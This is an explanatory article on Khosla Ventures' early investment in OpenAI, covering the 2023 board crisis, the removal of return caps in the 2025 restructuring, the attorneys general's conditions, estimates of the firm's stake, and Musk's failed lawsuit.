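On 1 December The Information published a profile in which Khosla admitted a mistake. As Mathews reported, he said his firm had invested without discussing or considering that the nonprofit's board, not Altman, had ultimate control of the business. He had been close enough to Altman to assume "there wasn't the risk of something like this." He added, "I probably should have worried about it. But I didn't."

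The admission is surprising because OpenAI had disclosed the risk. It put a warning to investors at the top of the paperwork, and another clause specified that the nonprofit kept control. Khosla also says he told Khosla Ventures' investors at the time that OpenAI was a nonprofit. He evidently knew the structure was unusual but relied on his friendship with Altman instead of asking who could fire him.

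More care might not have protected Khosla. OpenAI might have refused an investor who wanted a say in choosing the chief executive, and even Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, appeared surprised by the firing. The board had also shrunk from eight members when Khosla Ventures invested in 2019 to six by November 2023, so the simple majority needed to dismiss Altman fell from five to four.

### Did the structure work?

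One reading is that OpenAI's governance structure worked as written until others overrode it. The board existed to put the mission ahead of investors' money, and its independent members held no equity. They decided they could not trust Altman and removed him, although this threatened stakes worth billions of dollars. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Employees and Microsoft, who had no formal power over the board, then forced it to reverse the decision.

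Many of those employees had money at stake, including a pending sale of their shares. But Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed the letter because she feared her colleagues would otherwise move to Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

On the other reading, which is closer to Khosla's, the structure gave too much power to people with too little to lose. Four directors could endanger a company of 700 people without consulting any of its investors. Nadella called their handling of the firing "amateur city," and WilmerHale's findings about the board's haste support him. A director who had a large investment, or whom investors could replace, would probably have acted more carefully.

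But such a director would also have had a reason to keep a profitable chief executive whom the board did not trust. McCauley testified that she had been cautiously optimistic about OpenAI when she joined because it was "structured to resist pressure from investors." The directors' worst mistakes were procedural, and they could have questioned Altman, investigated properly and prepared an explanation without giving investors a vote. It is uncertain whether this would have kept the staff from leaving, since the board would still have been removing the person most of them wanted to work for.

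## What became of the return cap and the stake?

OpenAI abolished the return cap in October 2025, when it turned its for-profit arm into a corporation with ordinary stock. By then the company was worth about $500 billion, roughly five times the valuation at which an undiluted 5% stake would have reached the cap. Khosla Ventures presumably received stock, but OpenAI has not published how much.

### The later caps

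OpenAI had said it would offer lower multiples as it grew, and it did so with Microsoft. According to FindLaw's copy of the ruling in Musk's lawsuit, Microsoft invested another $2 billion in March 2021, with the right to redeem up to $12 billion. In January 2023 it agreed to invest $10 billion more, with the right to redeem up to $60 billion. Both caps were six times the investment, compared with 20 times in 2019 and 100 times for the first round. The 2023 money went into OpenAI Global, LLC, which replaced OpenAI LP as the company in which investors held their interests.

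The 2023 cap also grew by 20% a year from January 2025, so it could restrain an investor only if OpenAI grew even faster. The first increase raised the limit to $72 billion. OpenAI abolished the caps before the second, due in January 2026. If the increases compounded, the second would have raised the limit to $86.4 billion, and the eighth, in January 2032, would have let Microsoft redeem $258 billion on that one investment.

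Khosla Ventures' cap may also have risen, but no public evidence shows that it did. The court mentions annual increases only for Microsoft's 2023 investment, and *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, notes that OpenAI never disclosed the details of its caps. On Microsoft's schedule, a $5 billion limit would have become $6 billion in January 2025.

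### From capped interests to ordinary stock

Altman was discussing a restructuring with Microsoft as early as February 2022, partly to remove the nonprofit from formal control. In December 2024, OpenAI publicly proposed having a public benefit corporation run the business without the nonprofit. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

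The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the plan. After they intervened, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control, but it still planned to remove the caps. Altman wrote that the capped structure had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not when there were many strong AGI companies.

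OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, in the new OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All shareholders now owned the same type of stock, which rises in value with the company without a cap.

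Microsoft's gain is the easiest to measure. Its three known caps totaled $104 billion after the January 2025 increase, while Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, valued Microsoft's new stake at $135 billion. The stock was therefore worth more on the first day than Microsoft could have redeemed under those caps. The $104 billion excludes any cap on a further $750 million that Microsoft invested in late 2024, because the court did not give one. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* that Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, through 2032.

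Khosla Ventures' gain is harder to work out. Muppidi's *Who Will Own the New OpenAI, in One Chart* names the firm among the early backers whose returns OpenAI had capped, and The National Law Review reports that employees' capped profit units became standard equity. Neither account gives the rate at which first-round interests became shares. A capped claim on 5% of a company is worth less than 5% of its stock, so Khosla Ventures would have received a smaller percentage than it held before unless the exchange ignored the cap.

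At a $500 billion valuation, 1% of OpenAI was worth $5 billion, which equaled the original cap on Khosla Ventures' return. If dilution had already reduced the firm's share below 1%, its holding was still under the cap, and the recapitalization gave it only the chance of larger profits later. If its share was above 1%, the recapitalization may have increased the value of its stake immediately.

### Whether the charity lost out

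*Obsolete* objects that the change transferred future gains from the charity to investors. Brockman wrote in 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world." The nonprofit now gets 26%, before any dilution, instead of all profits above the caps. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, called this the greatest theft in human history.

The size of the loss depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns and on the total of the caps. That total was more than $250 billion in the original partnership and may have grown as OpenAI raised more money. The table compares the two arrangements, ignoring later dilution, the small direct stake the nonprofit reportedly held before, and the extra shares the nonprofit may receive.

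| OpenAI's lifetime profits | Nonprofit's 26% | Residual if caps total $250 billion | Residual if caps total $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $52 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $1 trillion | $260 billion | $750 billion | Nothing |
| $5 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $4.75 trillion | $4 trillion |

With caps of $250 billion, the nonprofit does better under the new arrangement only if lifetime profits stay below about $338 billion. With caps of $1 trillion, that threshold is about $1.35 trillion. The new structure is therefore better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is very successful but its profits stay below the threshold, and much worse if they go far above it, which is the outcome the caps were meant for.

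OpenAI partly addressed this with a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. If the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, equivalent to about 17% a year, the Foundation will receive what OpenAI calls "significant additional equity." OpenAI has not published the number of shares. *Obsolete* cites a report in The Information that they could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars at a valuation of $5 trillion. Even another $500 billion would bring the Foundation's stake to only $1.8 trillion at that valuation, less than half of either residual in the table.

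In OpenAI's defense, the residual was a distant and uncertain claim, whereas the Foundation now owns stock it can eventually sell. Under the capped structure, the nonprofit might have waited decades for substantial money. Its earlier direct stake was only about 2%, according to Not For Private Gain, based on 2023 press reports. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote that the nonprofit had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives," and announced that it would initially commit $25 billion to health and to protecting society from the risks of AI.

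Altman's own argument for removing the caps, which rested on competition, is weaker. If competition made enormous profits unlikely, the caps would rarely have limited anyone, and investors would have had little reason to want them gone. *Obsolete* argues that investors pushed for removal because they now saw a chance of reaching the caps. That seems right for Microsoft, whose stock was immediately worth more than its known caps. Some other investors may mainly have wanted a simpler company that could list on the stock market.

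Only the first round capped returns at 100 times the investment. An investor who buys in at a valuation of hundreds of billions of dollars takes less risk than Khosla Ventures did and could hardly expect the same terms. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argued that a limit of 100 times the investment does not really constrain fundraising, but that argument applies only to the first round.

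### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI also argues in its defense that the charity kept control. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, gives the nonprofit's board the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors and the power to remove them. The corporation must have the same mission as the nonprofit, and it needs the nonprofit's written approval to change that mission or to sell the company. The nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before approving either.

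On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the corporation's board, though he can attend its meetings. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar conditions, and adds that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, must not be on the corporation's board.

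These powers are real but narrower than the old ones. In OpenAI LP, the mission took priority over investors' financial interests in every decision, whereas it now has absolute priority only on safety and security. When the deal closed, the two boards also had the same members apart from Kolter, so the nonprofit directors' power to dismiss the corporation's board was mostly a power to dismiss themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 is a counterexample, although the board reversed it within days.

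Investors also gained a power they had lacked in 2023. Not For Private Gain found in the corporation's filings that shareholders can, by a two-thirds vote, remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months. At one vote per share, the Foundation could not block a removal alone, but the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining shares to outvote it. They would need Microsoft's support, but almost certainly not Khosla Ventures'.

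Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection after hiring the investment bank Moelis to analyze the deal. California's attorney general made non-objection conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI had said, including that the terms were financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. Neither attorney general ruled that the nonprofit had received a fair price, and outsiders cannot check whether it did without the terms of the warrant and the old caps.

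### Estimating the stake

In December 2023, Mathews reported that Khosla Ventures' stake was worth billions of dollars at the price of a pending sale of employee shares. She did not give a valuation for OpenAI, but if Khosla still held 5%, a stake worth at least $2 billion would value the company at $40 billion or more.

The table uses later valuations to show what Khosla Ventures' 5% would be worth without dilution, and what percentage would be worth exactly $5 billion, the original return cap. Neither figure is the firm's actual holding.

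| Date | Value of OpenAI | Undiluted 5% | Share worth $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $157 billion | $7.9 billion | 3.2% |
| March 2025 | $300 billion | $15 billion | 1.7% |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $25 billion | 1% |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | $42.6 billion | 0.6% |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | 0.4% |

The last valuation, $1.25 trillion, comes from press reports. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, relayed a Bloomberg report that investors had wired the $11 billion on 6 November. According to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, OpenAI had first sought a $1.4 trillion valuation, but some investors reduced their commitments when AI stocks fell.

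The true share must be well below 5% unless Khosla Ventures bought much more. Microsoft's 27% stake alone would have diluted an original 5% to about 3.7%, and OpenAI has also issued interests to thousands of employees and many other investors.

A much lower estimate has circulated since April 2026, when the investor Sheel Mohnot posted a spreadsheet of OpenAI's shareholders on X. Based on that spreadsheet, the financial news site Parameter reported that Khosla Ventures' 2019 position was worth about $1.5 billion, or 30 times the investment. That would be less than 0.2% of OpenAI at a valuation of $852 billion.

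The spreadsheet is weak evidence. Particle.news' *Leaked OpenAI Cap Table Shows Microsoft’s 17x Gain* calls it "reconstructed," and Wallstreetcn's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Structure* (2026) calls it a "suspected" leak. Its figure for Microsoft matches the company's public filings, but anyone could have copied it from them. The Khosla Ventures figure is hard to reconcile with the report that the stake was already worth billions in 2023, when OpenAI was worth far less. If dilution alone explained the fall from 5%, the 2019 owners of OpenAI LP would together have kept only about 3.5% of the company through their original interests. Khosla Ventures may have sold some of its stake or received a poor conversion rate, or the spreadsheet may be wrong.

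If the spreadsheet is right, though, the cap never limited Khosla Ventures, because OpenAI would have to be worth about $2.8 trillion before the firm's holding there reached the $5 billion cap. If the firm instead held an undiluted 5%, abolishing the cap would have been worth $57.5 billion to it by November 2026. The truth is probably between these extremes, but public evidence does not narrow the range further.

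Later trades could also have changed the total, but Khosla Ventures does not publish its purchases and sales. The Financial Times did not name the firm among the backers of the autumn 2026 round, who included Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, but its list was incomplete.

OpenAI filed for a stock market listing on 8 June 2026, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026) reported. It filed confidentially, which lets regulators review a prospectus before the public sees it, and no public version appears to have followed. OpenAI now plans to list in 2027. The public prospectus may still not name Khosla Ventures, because American rules generally require companies to identify only directors, senior executives, owners of more than 5% of a class of voting stock, and anyone selling shares in the offering.

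### Musk's attempt to undo the conversion

Musk's lawsuit asked the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure, remove Altman from the board and redirect $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. If he had won all of this, Khosla Ventures might have lost its new shares, or at least its chance to sell them on the stock market soon.

The trial ended on 18 May 2026. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only questions about the time limit. They did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charitable trust, so the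 verdict did not vindicate the conversion.

Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The judge suggested that he would struggle because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. It is unclear whether he has filed the appeal, and there appears to have been no ruling by early December 2026.

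### Raising money on the bet

Khosla Ventures benefited from its reputation as OpenAI's first venture backer before any listing. In July 2026 it was in talks to raise up to $5.5 billion, its largest fundraising ever and up from around $4 billion a year earlier. Dina (2026), in *Khosla Ventures is raising up to $5.5bn, its biggest ever*, presented the plan as an attempt to repeat the OpenAI bet at a larger scale. About $1 billion would go to the youngest startups, $2 billion to slightly older ones and $2.5 billion to more mature companies.

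The firm declined to comment and its pitch to investors is private, so how much the pitch relied on OpenAI can only be inferred. The firm advertises the investment on its website. It would earn fees on the new money whether or not OpenAI's value lasts. Venture firms commonly charge investors about 2% a year, which on $5.5 billion would be $110 million, more than twice what Khosla Ventures put into OpenAI in 2019.
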